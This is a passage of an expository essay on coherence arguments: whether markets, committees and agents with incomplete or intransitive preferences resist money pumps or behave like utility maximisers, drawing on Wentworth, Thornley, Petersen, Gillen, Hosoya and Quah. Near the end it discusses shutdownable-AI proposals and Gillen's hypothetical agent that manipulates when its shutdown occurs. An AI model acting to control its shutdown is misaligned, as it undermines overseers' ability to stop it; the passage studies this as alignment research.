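loads of timber. A single agent has one indifference curve through each holding. This market has a different curve through (10, 10) for every value of s. The two-resource guarantee is no help, because there is no exchange-rate field over the totals for it to apply to.

The market's exchange rate can depend on its history. Suppose it starts from the middle row, and a merchant sells one sack of grain for half a load of timber to whichever trader reaches him first. The total becomes (11, 9.5) either way. After the two have traded with each other again, a sack is worth 0.860 loads if A got the bargain and 0.837 if B did. A larger windfall makes a bigger difference. If one trader instead gains ten units of each resource, the total is (20, 20), and a sack is worth 1.43 loads if the windfall went to A but only 0.70 if it went to B. The market would therefore sell grain for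 one load a sack only if B got the windfall.

Yet a merchant cannot pump this market with a series of offers if neither trader ever accepts a trade that makes them worse off. If the market ended with less of both resources than it started with, the original total would have been enough to make both traders better off than they were at the start. This is impossible because they had already made every mutually beneficial trade with each other. The same reasoning rules out a series of trades that restores the total and leaves either trader better off.

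John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment, took this to be a gap in the usual coherence arguments. *Why Not Subagents?* recounts that he first asked what utility function the world's financial markets have. He concluded that a market of utility maximisers resists exploitation but is not itself a utility maximiser, because its preferences depend on the path it has taken. He then argued that any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences could be seen as a market or committee of utility maximisers.

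The two-trader market supports the first of these conclusions without contradicting Hosoya's theorem, which assumes that present holdings fix the exchange rates. For an agent with hidden state, resistance to money pumps is much weaker evidence of a utility function over what outsiders can see.

### When a market does behave like one agent

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when the distribution of wealth makes no difference to what a group of consumers buys in total. At any given prices, each of them must divide an extra pound of wealth among the goods in the same way as the others. Algebraically, consumer i with wealth mᵢ buys

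aᵢ(p) + b(p)mᵢ

at prices p. The first term can differ from person to person, but b(p) must be the same for everyone. Moving a pound from one person to another then leaves total purchases unchanged, and the group buys what a single *representative agent* with all the wealth would buy.

Traders A and B violate this condition, because A spends two thirds of any extra wealth on grain and B only one third. If both had A's utility function, a sack of grain would be worth 2Y/X loads of timber however the goods were divided between them. The condition also allows some differences in taste. If the utility functions were x + 4 ln y and x + 6 ln y, both traders would spend any extra wealth on grain. They would hold timber in the ratio 4 to 6, and the market would behave like one agent with the utility function x + 10 ln y. But this works only while both have some grain left. At a total of (10, 10),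 a load of timber would be worth 0.4 sacks instead of one if the first trader owned everything.

Even a fixed distribution of initial holdings doesn't make a market resemble a single consumer. In *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes*, Hands (2012) connects the integrability problem to theorems of Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu, which address the same question for markets as a whole. According to these theorems, individual utility maximisation places very few restrictions on how the market's total demand responds to prices.

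A market's lack of a utility function is different from what economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent, though Wentworth equates them. Gorman's condition requires that one agent represent the market under *every* distribution of wealth, and a market that fails it may still have a utility function if something keeps the distribution fixed. Suppose A and B agree to redistribute after every trade so that each always has half the combined wealth. Then s = ½, a sack of grain is worth Y/X loads, and the market maximises XY, although A and B still have different tastes. The example with varying shares does show that no utility function over *totals* fits every history, but it does not rule out one over some fuller description.

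A utility function that depends on who owns what, using four numbers instead of two, would make the hidden state explicit and explain why the market treats a gain for A differently from an equal gain for B. But the market doesn't behave as though it ranked all these allocations. It never moves wealth between A and B, because whoever lost wealth would object.

The agreement to share equally would settle such cases, but only if it were binding. Under it, selling a little grain from (10, 10) at 1.5 loads per sack raises XY but makes A worse off, because the redistribution afterwards takes more from A than the sale brings in. A would want to back out. The traders also need some further standard of fairness, because their utility functions don't determine that the shares should be equal. Multiplying either function by a constant doesn't change that trader's choices.

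They can still do better than a simple veto. Suppose an outsider offers to take one sack of grain from A and give two to B. A would refuse this offer alone, but if B gives A one and a half sacks in return, both end up half a sack ahead. If they can't transfer grain to each other but expect offers to favour each of them equally often, they could agree in advance to accept all such offers. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that contracts of this sort can turn a committee into a utility maximiser. Without a transfer or a contract, A vetoes this offer, B vetoes the same offer with the roles swapped, and together they miss a net gain of one sack each time.

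## Agents that refuse a trade in both directions

An exchange-rate field gives the trader one exchange rate at each holding. Between almost any small trade and its reverse, the trader would then accept one of the two, and it is undecided only when the trade is at exactly its own rates. Using such a field therefore assumes that the trader can compare nearly all neighbouring holdings, which is a local form of completeness. The guarantee of a utility function for two resources relies on that assumption.

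Some agents have a range of rates instead of a single rate. Such an agent refuses to buy or sell at any price inside its range. The economist Michael Mandler discusses these agents in the *Introduction* to a book on economic choice without smooth trade-offs. One of his examples is environmental quality, where people consistently judge the harm of a slight deterioration to be far greater than the benefit of a slight improvement.

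### A committee of two

Suppose a committee of two, Grace and Tim, manages a store of x sacks of grain and y loads of timber. Grace ranks holdings by x²y and Tim by xy², and the committee trades only if both gain. Their preferences match those of the two market traders in the previous section, but Grace and Tim both judge one shared store, so the committee has no hidden distribution of wealth.

At (10, 10), Grace values a sack of grain at two loads of timber and Tim values it at half a load. The committee will sell a sack only for more than two loads, because Grace objects to anything less. It will buy a sack only for less than half a load, because Tim objects to anything more. At every rate in between, it refuses both to buy and to sell.

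| Holding (grain, timber) | Grace's x²y | Tim's xy² |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| (10.1, 10.1) | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| (11, 9) | 1,089 | 891 |

For the committee, (11, 9) is neither better nor worse than (10, 10), but the two are not equally good either. If they were, the committee would prefer (10.1, 10.1) to (11, 9), but Grace still objects to that exchange. This is a *preferential gap*, where the committee prefers neither option even after one is slightly improved.

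No utility function represents a ranking with a gap, since any two numbers can be compared. Treating the gap as a tie doesn't help, because (11, 9) would then tie with both (10, 10) and (10.1, 10.1), although the committee prefers (10.1, 10.1) to (10, 10). Measuring holdings against balanced ones also fails, because no balanced holding matches (11, 9). A balanced holding is better than (11, 9) if it has more than about 10.29 units of each resource, and worse if it has less than about 9.62.

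Smoothness does not rule this out. The edges of the committee's range, 2y/x and y/(2x) loads per sack, both vary as smoothly as possible.

### Corners everywhere

A complete ranking can also produce a range of rates, but only at exceptional holdings. Suppose Grace and Tim cautiously judge each holding by the smaller of their two numbers. That smaller number is a utility function, and it ranks holdings exactly as the trader with corners did in the earlier example from Diasakos and Gerasimou. That trader refused small trades only when it had equal amounts of both resources. Mandler calls such agents safety biased because their choices favour the holdings on which their different assessments agree.

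The original committee has a range of rates at *every* holding. Mandler states that, under mild conditions, an agent's preferences must be incomplete if its better-than sets have a corner of at least some minimum size everywhere. The reason is simple when there are two resources and the agent favours mixtures. As a trader moves along an indifference curve and gains grain, the value of a sack never rises, and at a corner like the committee's it falls to a quarter. A value of 1,024 loads can fall like this only five times before it reaches one load, so almost all points on the curve have no such corner.

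Mandler also argues that gaps explain behaviour that indifference cannot, such as when two people choosing a film each say they don't mind and ask the other to decide. If their preferences were complete, continuous and increasing, exact ties would be extremely rare, because the options exactly as good as a given one form a thin surface. Gaps are common and remain when the options change slightly. For example, the committee cannot rank (11, 9) against any holding close enough to (10, 10).

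He argues from history that completeness has lost its original justification. Nineteenth-century economists thought people compared goods by the pleasure each increment delivered, which would explain why people have definite exchange rates and can compare everything. Their successors dropped this psychological theory but kept completeness. This shows that completeness needs a defence, but doesn't rule one out.

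### Several utility functions at once

The committee ranks one holding at least as high as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both x²y and xy². A *multi-utility representation* generalises this to a family of functions: holding a is at least as good as holding b exactly when u(a) ≥ u(b) for every u in the family.

Every transitive ranking in which each holding is at least as good as itself has such a representation. For each holding z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x is at least as good as z, and 0 otherwise. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every z that y is at least as good as, so u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z. Conversely, suppose u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z. Since y is at least as good as itself, u_y(y) = 1, so u_y(x) = 1 too, which means x is at least as good as y.

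These functions jump between 0 and 1, but Özgür Evren and Efe Ok proved in 2011 that continuous ones exist for holdings like the trader's, provided that "at least as good as" is preserved under limits. Preferences therefore don't have to be complete to be described by a family of utility functions, though completeness is what reduces the family to a single function.

Representing an agent with a family of utility functions does not show that the agent contains anything corresponding to those functions, and the same is true of a single utility function. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) considers someone who is unwilling to judge a career in law at least as good as a career as a clarinettist, or the reverse. The person's preferences may be incomplete, or they may be indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about which of several rankings is the person's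 own. A family of utility functions fits either interpretation.

### A continuity condition that removes the gaps

David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that certain continuity conditions force a ranking to be complete. The ranking must be transitive, and at least one holding must be strictly better than another. The theorem also requires the following for every holding x:

- **Closed weak comparisons:** the set of holdings at least as good as x, and the set of holdings that x is at least as good as, both include their boundaries.
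- **Open strict comparisons:** if y is strictly better or strictly worse than x, so is every holding close enough to y.

If the space of holdings is also *connected*, meaning that it is all in one piece, the ranking has no gaps.

When more is always better, the proof is short. Suppose there were a gap between (11, 9) and (10, 10). The holding (9, 9) is worse than both, and gradually adding grain turns it into (11, 9).

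1. While the current holding is strictly worse than both, open strict comparisons ensure that it remains so for at least a little longer.
2. Suppose it has been strictly worse than both up to some point. At that point, closed weak comparisons ensure that both are still at least as good as it.
3. Neither can be merely as good as it. If one were, the other would be at least as good as that one by transitivity, and there would be no gap. So both are still strictly better.
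4. The current holding therefore remains strictly worse than both all the way to (11, 9), which would have to be worse than itself.

The committee violates open strict comparisons. As the grain increases, the store reaches about (10.54, 9). Grace regards this holding as exactly as good as (10, 10) and Tim regards it as worse, so the committee still strictly prefers (10, 10). With even slightly more grain, Grace would prefer the new holding and the committee would no longer rank the two. If the committee instead counted a holding as better only when both members strictly gain, its strict comparisons would be open, but its weak comparisons would no longer be closed. The holding (10, 10) would be better than every holding on the way to (10.54, 9) but unranked against (10.54, 9) itself.

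The two conditions are equivalent for a complete ranking, because y is at least as good as x whenever x is not strictly better than y. For an incomplete ranking they are different requirements, and together they rule out every gap, so requiring both is more than a technical convenience. But they differ only at exact thresholds, like the one near (10.54, 9), which no measurement with a margin of error could locate. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to expect real agents to have complete preferences.

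M. Ali Khan and Metin Uyanık have since generalised Schmeidler's result and shown how much it depends on connectedness. Suppose a trader could hold less than five sacks of grain or more than six, but nothing in between. It could rank all the holdings within each region by a continuous utility function and never compare holdings between the two. This ranking satisfies both continuity conditions but is incomplete.

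### A loss that no preference forces

A gap can lead to a loss. Suppose the committee has (10.1, 10.1), and a merchant offers to exchange this for (11, 9), and then (11, 9) for (10, 10). The committee has no preference against either exchange. If it accepts both, it ends up with less of everything than it started with.

This pump never gives the agent a reason to trade, whereas a cycle of strict preferences does. An agent that chooses arbitrarily might accept both offers, but it could refuse either one without acting against its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent can prevent the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. A committee that follows this rule after trading (10.1, 10.1) for (11, 9) refuses (10, 10) and keeps (11, 9).

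Thornley also argues that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the rule forbids B because the agent turned down something better, A, and the only remaining option is C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so turning down A could only lead to something worse. An agent that foresaw this would have chosen A.

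Gustafsson, whose book argues that rationality requires completeness, rejects this defence. Once the committee has (11, 9), the better holding (10.1, 10.1) is no longer available. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson says that an option the agent could have chosen earlier gives it no reason to rule out (10, 10) now. His basis is a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that only the options still available should matter.

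Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, the rule is easy to follow. The committee only has to use its history to choose between options when it prefers neither, whereas a trader with cyclic preferences must at some point refuse something it wants in order to stick to a plan. Thornley's question also differs from Gustafsson's. He asks whether advanced artificial agents *will* have complete preferences, and an agent that can avoid losses this easily has little pressure to change.

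Mandler recommends another rule, which is to keep the present holding unless the alternative is strictly better. Economists usually classify sticking to the status quo as a bias, but he argues that this rule makes it a sensible protection. He claims that an agent following the rule never ends up with something worse than another strategy could have reached. This is true if every offer is available whatever the agent holds. It can fail if some offers depend on earlier trades. Suppose the committee has (10, 10), and the merchant will offer (10.1, 10.1) only in exchange for (11, 9). The committee refuses to trade for (11, 9), so it keeps (10, 10) when it could have had more of everything.

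### Planning with gaps

The agent can avoid both kinds of loss by choosing among whole plans. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Sami Petersen, formalises this idea as a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences, rules out any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point, and follows one of the rest.

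The rule builds on Bradley (2015), who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. Bradley requires only *Suzumura consistency*, which rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons that contains a strict preference. Petersen proves that an agent with this property cannot be forced into a sure loss when it knows what its choices lead to, even if it never looks ahead. If the agent also plans with Petersen's rule, it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain that it could foresee. This also holds under uncertainty, and a version of the rule that works backwards from the end covers cases where the probability of an event depends on the agent's plans.

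These results refute the claim that incomplete preferences inevitably lead to dominated choices, which are worse by the agent's own standards than others it could have made. They do not establish whether an agent that avoids such choices ends up acting as though its preferences were complete.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that it does, because a committee's members would make contracts that complete its preferences. Nate Soares, another writer on AI alignment, had persuaded Wentworth of this.

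Suppose the committee will face one of two situations, with equal probability. Either it has (10, 10) and is offered (11, 9), or it has (11, 9) and is offered (10.1, 10.1). It can accept or refuse in each situation, so it has four possible plans.

| Plan | Result if it starts with (10, 10) | Result if it starts with (11, 9) | A complete ranking that gives the same choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either offer | (11, 9) | (10.1, 10.1) | (11, 9) in the middle |
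| Accept only (11, 9) | (11, 9) | (11, 9) | (11, 9) at the top |
| Accept only (10.1, 10.1) | (10, 10) | (10.1, 10.1) | (11, 9) at the bottom |
| Refuse either offer | (10, 10) | (11, 9) | none |

If each member can veto a trade, the committee refuses either offer and has an even chance of (10, 10) or (11, 9). If Grace and Tim agree beforehand to accept either offer, they keep the same chance of (11, 9) but replace the chance of (10, 10) with an equal chance of (10.1, 10.1). Both gain on average, however they weigh risks.

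If the two situations are not equally likely, the contract can randomise. Suppose the committee starts with (10, 10) a quarter of the time and (11, 9) the rest of the time. It can agree to accept (11, 9) whenever it is offered, but to accept (10.1, 10.1) only a third of the times it is offered. The committee still ends up with (11, 9) three quarters of the time, but the other quarter of the time it now gets (10.1, 10.1) instead of (10, 10).

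Wentworth and Lorell claim that an improvement of this kind is possible whenever the agent prefers B to A and has a gap between some third option C and each of A and B. If no such trio exists, the options fall into groups according to their gaps and ties, and numbering the groups gives a utility function. They present the argument as a sketch. It assumes that the members agree about the probability of each offer, and it yields no improvement if a necessary trade can never happen.

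The contract makes the committee's choices consistent, but the resulting utility function also depends on which offers the members expect. With the contract in the example, the committee treats these three holdings as a trader with utility x⁵y⁴ would. If the offers had involved (9, 11) instead of (11, 9), the function would have been x⁴y⁵. If all four offers were equally likely, accepting any of them would again improve the committee's prospects, so it would rank (10, 10) below both (11, 9) and (9, 11), even though (10, 10) is an equal mixture of the two and both members favour mixtures.

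### Thornley's reply

Thornley answers that the veto rule causes the loss, and that an agent can replace the rule without completing its preferences. If the agent foresees the relevant offers, it can avoid the dominated plan. If it doesn't foresee them, it won't know that it missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. A designer who foresees the offers might give complete preferences to an agent that doesn't, but could also deliberately choose incomplete ones.

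He adds that committing in advance does not always help. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B, which it cannot rank. In one of two equally likely cases, choosing B would later give it access to an improved version of A. In the other, choosing A would later give it access to an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the chance that it misses an improved version of the option it chose is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever the value of p.

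Wentworth replies that foresight is not enough, because real agents rarely know which trades will become available. Thornley responds by treating an uncertain series of offers as a gamble and applying the agent's preferences to that gamble. This requires a view about how an agent with gaps in its preferences should compare gambles. In the table, the committee never disprefers the result of refusing either offer to the result of accepting it in the same situation. A principle called Statewise Maximality therefore permits the committee not to disprefer the plan of refusing. Another principle, Stochastic Dominance, depends only on the overall chances of each result, and requires the committee to prefer accepting either offer. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends Stochastic Dominance in cases like this.

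If Stochastic Dominance is right, a planning agent must avoid the last row of the table, as Wentworth and Lorell say. But it can choose any of the other three plans without a contract, and it doesn't have to make the same choice next time. Although each of these three plans matches some complete ranking, the agent doesn't have to adopt any of those rankings permanently.

### Does a chosen plan complete the preferences?

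Petersen calls the possible loss of gaps through repeated choice *trammelling*. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that does not show it preferred hay, because both plans were permissible when it chose.

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that this distinction is of little use if the agent fixes its plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that the same agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. They care about this because Thornley has proposed using gaps in preferences to build AI systems that humans can shut down. An agent with no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time would have no reason to spend resources on controlling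 its shutdown button. Wentworth wants to know what such an agent will do to the button, which can't be determined from a list of permissible plans.

Trammelling can occur if new options appear unexpectedly. Suppose the committee turns down (10.1, 10.1) in favour of (11, 9), and a merchant then offers (10, 10). A rule against accepting anything worse than an earlier option now requires the committee to keep (11, 9), although it has no preference between that and (10, 10). Petersen proves that trammelling is limited if the options divide into classes, with every pair comparable within a class and no pair comparable across classes. The agent then remains free to choose between the best options of the different classes.

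That result does not cover a trader that always prefers more. The holding (12, 12) is better than both (11, 9) and (10, 10), so it would have to be in the same class as each of them, but those two cannot share a class. The same problem arises for any two unranked holdings, because a holding that has the larger of their two amounts of each resource is better than both. Petersen's other result, that no trammelling occurs if the set of available options stays fixed, does not depend on these classes.

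### Gillen's money pump

Jeremy Gillen, another writer on AI alignment, later tried to turn Wentworth and Lorell's argument into a money pump. Suppose the committee has (10, 10), and a merchant offers to swap it for (11, 9). If the committee accepts, there is an even chance that the merchant will then offer (10.1, 10.1). Gillen first argued that keeping (10, 10) is a mistake, because accepting the swap might lead to something better and could not lead to anything worse.

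Thornley replied that this principle produces cyclic preferences. Let A be (10, 10) and B be (11, 9), and let a plus or minus sign mean a tenth of a unit more or less of each resource. By Gillen's principle, B is better than a gamble between B− and A+, that gamble is better than A, A is better than a gamble between A− and B+, and that gamble is better than B. These preferences would expose agents to money pumps, which the principle was meant to prevent.

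Gillen revises the pump by letting the agent pay to complete its preferences before the merchant makes any offers. Suppose the committee knows that it will otherwise toss a coin between keeping (10, 10) and accepting (11, 9) for good. If it instead commits to accepting (11, 9), and then (10.1, 10.1) if the merchant offers it, it has an even chance of ending up with either of those holdings. This replaces the chance of (10, 10) with an equal chance of (10.1, 10.1), which is better for both members, so both would gain on average by paying a small enough fee.

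An agent that can plan need not pay, since it can follow the better plan anyway. Gillen later decided that he had misread Thornley's rule, and that an agent is immune to the pump if it chooses the best plan at the start and keeps to it. He maintained that any single run of such an agent's choices looks just like a run of choices by an agent with complete preferences. Thornley replied that the difference appears across choices. An agent with gaps in its preferences can refuse to pay to shift probability in either direction between A and B, and also between A and B+. No agent with a single utility function would refuse all four shifts if the payment were small enough compared with the improvement from B to B+.

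Choosing a plan at random can bring the problem back. Keeping (10, 10) and permanently accepting (11, 9) are each permissible plans, but tossing a coin between them is worse than the committed plan. The agent therefore has to treat the coin toss as a plan of its own and compare it with the rest. Tan Zhi-Xuan, an AI researcher, rejects assigning probabilities to one's own future decisions. Gillen answers that an agent's actions are events in the world like any others, so a capable agent should be able to predict them. His answer is more convincing when the agent has a record of its own behaviour to learn from.

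Gillen has also applied the argument to shutdown. In his example, an AI agent has a 90 per cent chance of good luck and a 10 per cent chance of bad luck, and by default it shuts itself down half the time in either case. It ends up lucky and running 45 per cent of the time, unlucky and running 5 per cent, and shut down 50 per cent. If it instead always shuts down after bad luck, and 44.4 per cent of the time after good luck, it still shuts down half the time but never runs after bad luck. The agent has no preference between running and shutting down, yet it has a reason to control when shutdown happens. Tan points out that Thornley acknowledged cases like this as a limitation in the original proposal.

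## Whether the agent finds and chooses the best available holding

A trader with no gaps in its preferences and a utility function can still end up with a poor holding. The function ranks every holding the trader could have, but the trader may know only its marginal values at its current holding.

Suppose such a trader can exchange as much as it likes at fixed market prices. It keeps trading while it can get more for a resource than the resource is worth to it, and it stops when its own exchange rates match the market's. If the prices are p and its stock is worth m at those prices, its *stopping points* are the holdings x that use all its wealth (p·x = m) and satisfy g(x) = λp for some positive number λ. This definition leaves open whether a stopping point is the best holding the trader can afford and whether the trader ever reaches one.

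### Stopping at the worst holding

If grain and timber traded one for one, the earlier trader with marginal values (x, y) would stop at its worst available holding. With ten units to divide, it would stop at (5, 5). Under the utility function x² + y², (5, 5) scores 50, (6, 4) scores 52, (9, 1) scores 82, and the extremes, (10, 0) and (0, 10), score 100.

This trader likes to specialise, because the more grain it has, the more it values grain. Its preferences violate *convexity*, which requires a mixture of two holdings to be at least as good as the worse of the two. The holding (5, 5) is an equal mixture of (9, 1) and (1, 9) but is worse than both.

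Hosoya states convexity as a condition on exchange rates, which he calls the *weak weak axiom*. For any two holdings a and b,

if g(a)·b ≤ g(a)·a, then g(b)·a ≥ g(b)·b.

Equivalently, if a trader at a would gain by moving slightly away from b, then at b it would gain by moving slightly towards a. The specialising trader violates this, because at each of (6, 4) and (4, 6) it wants to move away from the other.

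There is also a local test. After the trader makes a small trade at exactly its own rates, repeating the trade on the same terms should not look like a gain. The specialising trader fails this test at (5, 5). It is indifferent to swapping a little timber for the same amount of grain, but after the swap it values grain more than timber and wants to swap again.

### Why convexity makes stopping points best

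Suppose a trader stops at a, and b is another holding it can afford. The trader's rates at a match the market's, so g(a)·b ≤ g(a)·a. By the weak weak axiom, a small move from b towards a is not a loss. The trader can also afford every holding on the straight line from b to a, so the same is true at each of them. If the trader has a utility function, its utility therefore never falls on the way from b to a, so a is at least as good as b.

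Without convex preferences, the trader can fail to reach the best holding it can afford at some prices. Suppose a mixture of a and b is worse than both. Then the line between a and b has a least preferred point, c, where small moves along the line are neither gains nor losses. If prices match the rates at which the trader is willing to swap resources at c, then a, b and c all cost the same. At those prices the trader stops at c, although it could afford either a or b and prefers both to c.

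Hosoya proves three results about this for locally Lipschitz fields whose marginal values are never negative and never all zero:

- The weak weak axiom holds if and only if the trader's stopping points, at all prices and levels of wealth, are exactly the best affordable holdings according to some complete comparison of holdings. The comparison need not be transitive, but it must not have thick bands of ties: arbitrarily close to any holding at least as good as b, there must be one that is strictly better than b.
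- The weak weak axiom and Ville's axiom both hold if and only if the stopping points are exactly the best affordable holdings according to a complete and transitive ranking. The ranking then has a utility function that favours mixtures.
- Under a stricter condition, the *weak axiom*, the trader has at most one stopping point at any given prices and wealth. This condition says that if g(a)·b ≤ g(a)·a and b differs from a, then g(b)·a > g(b)·b.

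The last result follows from the weak axiom. If two different holdings a and b were both stopping points at the same prices, they would cost the same, so g(a)·b would equal g(a)·a and g(b)·a would equal g(b)·b, which the axiom forbids. A trader that always values grain and timber equally satisfies only the weaker condition. When grain and timber trade one for one, every affordable division is a stopping point, and all are equally good.

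None of these results guarantees that a stopping point exists. If timber costs twice as much as grain, the trader that values them equally will sell timber until it has none left.

### Getting there one trade at a time

To describe the search for a stopping point, Hosoya supposes that the trader follows a rule h, which gives the direction and speed of its trading at each holding. The rule must be continuous and satisfy two conditions:

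1. At every affordable holding except the stopping point, the trade is a gain at the trader's current rates, so g(x)·h(x) > 0.
2. When the trader has no wealth left to spend, the trade costs nothing at market prices or releases wealth, so p·h(x) ≤ 0.

Any such rule counts as a method of improvement, however roundabout. The trader's holding then follows the differential equation x′(t) = h(x(t)).

Hosoya proves that, for fields with at most one stopping point at any prices and wealth, every method succeeds if and only if the weak weak axiom and Ville's axiom both hold. A method succeeds if a trader converges to the stopping point whenever it starts close enough to that point or its path stays forever inside a closed and bounded region of positive holdings.

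Three traders show how the axioms matter. Each has a total of 30 units of grain, timber and ore, which trade at equal prices. Each trader's only stopping point is 10 units of each good, written (10, 10, 10).

| Marginal values | Weak weak axiom | Ville's axiom | How (10, 10, 10) compares with other holdings of 30 units | Trading step by step from one of those holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (yz, xz, xy) | holds | holds | best | always leads there |
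| (x, y, z) | fails | holds | worst | never leads there |
| (y, z, x) | holds unless amounts are very unequal | fails | better than each of them | may never lead there |

The trader with marginal values (yz, xz, xy) has the utility function xyz. Every method of improvement raises xyz, so the trader can't return to an earlier holding. It can't run out of anything either, because xyz would then fall to zero. Its holding can settle only where no improvement remains, which is at (10, 10, 10).

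The trader with marginal values (x, y, z) also gains utility at every step, but moves away from the stopping point. Hosoya uses a two-resource version of this trader to explain why his definition of success needs both parts. With ten units to divide, one permissible rule moves the trader away from (5, 5) at a speed equal to its distance from that point. A trader starting at (5.1, 4.9) runs out of timber after about four units of time. Its path doesn't stay within any closed and bounded region of positive holdings, so the rule meets the requirement about paths that do, but it fails the requirement about nearby starting points.

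### Improving for ever without arriving

The trader with the field (y, z, x) could be led round a loop by a merchant. It can also go round one without any help. Suppose it changes its grain at the rate y − z, its timber at the rate z − x and its ore at the rate x − y. These rates add up to zero, so it always has 30 units. Its rate of gain is

y(y − z) + z(z − x) + x(x − y) = ½[(x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²],

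which is positive unless the three amounts are equal. Yet x² + y² + z² never changes, so the trader stays at the same distance from (10, 10, 10). If it starts at (11, 10, 9), it gains at a steady rate of 3 and goes round in a circle for ever. (To cover holdings worth less than 30 as well, we can add the unspent wealth to each of the three rates.)

The agent can move away from the stopping point, (10, 10, 10), while improving at every step. If it adds a tenth of its displacement from that point to its trading rule, every trade is still a gain, but its distance from the point grows by about 44 per cent with each circuit. Starting from (11, 10, 9), it runs out of one resource after about six circuits.

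The problem is not a lack of convexity. The field (y, z, x) satisfies even the weak axiom for all holdings where x² + y² + z² is less than 2(xy + yz + zx). This region includes every circle around (10, 10, 10) that the trader can complete without running out of something. The weak weak axiom fails only for very unequal holdings, such as those near (10, 1, 1).

In his abstract, Hosoya says that a consumer can find the stopping point if and only if its behaviour is consistent with utility maximisation. He proves a weaker claim, about *every* method of improvement at *every* set of prices. The trader with the field (y, z, x) reaches (10, 10, 10) if it always makes the trade that brings the fastest gain. A trader without a utility function may therefore do well with a good method, but it can't rely on every method that improves its position at each step.

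The general result may also depend on letting the trader leave wealth unspent. To show that some method fails whenever Ville's axiom fails, Hosoya gives the trader more than enough wealth to afford a full loop of improving trades. The trader then circles forever without spending the surplus, even though it would gain by buying more of everything. A rule requiring it to spend all its wealth would exclude this example, and Hosoya leaves open whether the theorem would still hold. The circle for the field (y, z, x) does not depend on unspent wealth.

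Even if an agent satisfies both axioms, it can trade too much at once. If a trader with utility xy starts at (6, 4) and swaps three sacks for three loads, the trader moves past the best holding, (5, 5), to (3, 7), and utility falls from 24 to 21.

### A best choice without transitivity

Although the trader with the field (y, z, x) has no utility function, its stopping point, (10, 10, 10), can reasonably be called its best choice. Moving straight there from any other holding of 30 units is a gain all the way. This includes the three holdings in the merchant's loop, (11, 10, 9), (10, 9, 11) and (9, 11, 10), each of which the trader would give up for another. The trader would have no best choice if it could choose only among those three, but it has one, (10, 10, 10), when it can also choose mixtures of them.

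The HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences* motivates the study of such agents with the idea that someone who is a little irrational, or can't compare everything, should still be able to find a most preferred affordable bundle. Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that this is possible without transitivity, under conditions that include convexity.

Quah's *Weak Axiomatic Demand Theory* (2000) gives a simpler proof, which shows why mixtures matter. For any finite list of holdings that use all the trader's wealth, there is a mixture of them that the trader can move slightly towards from any holding on the list without loss. For the merchant's three holdings, (10, 10, 10) is such a mixture. Quah extends this from finite lists to all the holdings the trader can afford, and continuity then ensures that the resulting holding is a stopping point.

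Quah's conditions apply to the set of holdings at least as good as a given one. This set must be closed and convex, with no flat stretch at the given holding, and more of any resource must be better. A further condition ensures that the strictly better holdings fill essentially all of the set. The trader then has exactly one best choice at any positive prices and wealth. Quah also proves the converse, that a rule for choosing holdings comes from preferences of this kind if it is continuous, satisfies the weak axiom and meets some routine conditions.

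### A function of two holdings

A number for each *pair* of holdings can describe a non-transitive trader, though a number for each single holding cannot. *The Nontransitive Consumer* (Shafer, 1974) showed that a continuous function of this kind can represent a class of non-transitive preferences, and that the consumer's purchases then solve a constrained maximisation problem. The function S(a, b) is positive if the trader prefers b to a, negative if it prefers a to b, and changes sign when a and b swap places.

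Quah builds one from the trader's choices. Let Q(a) be the prices at which a trader with one unit of wealth would choose a. Then

S(a, b) = b·Q(a) − a·Q(b).

The trader compares the cost of b at the prices for a with the cost of a at the prices for b, and prefers whichever costs more.

For the field (y, z, x), this function reproduces the cycle among the merchant's three holdings and also puts (10, 10, 10) above all of them. It gives a more surprising result for a trader that chooses exactly as the utility function xyz would recommend. That trader always spends a third of its wealth on each resource, so Q(x, y, z) = (1/(3x), 1/(3y), 1/(3z)). Now consider this sequence of exchanges:

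(10, 10, 10) → (40, 5, 5) → (20, 20, 2.5) → (10, 10, 10).

In each exchange, the new holding costs about 1.67 at the old holding's prices, and the old holding costs 1.42 at the new holding's prices. According to S, the trader strictly prefers the new holding every time, even though xyz stays at 1,000.

A trader with these preferences makes the same choices in every market as a trader that maximises xyz. It also has the same exchange rates, so no loop of small trades can exploit it. But a merchant who offered the three large exchanges directly could bring it back to the holding it started with. Quah points out that his construction doesn't produce transitive preferences even when transitive preferences would explain the same choices. A trader may therefore choose the best affordable holding at all prices, just as a utility maximiser would, and still compare distant holdings inconsistently.

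### Dropping completeness as well

Similar results hold for agents that refuse trades in both directions. Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 1974 that markets can reach equilibrium even if consumers' preferences are neither complete nor transitive. In *Nontransitive-Nontotal Consumer Theory* (1986), Kim and Richter proved another equilibrium theorem and characterised such consumers by conditions on their choices.

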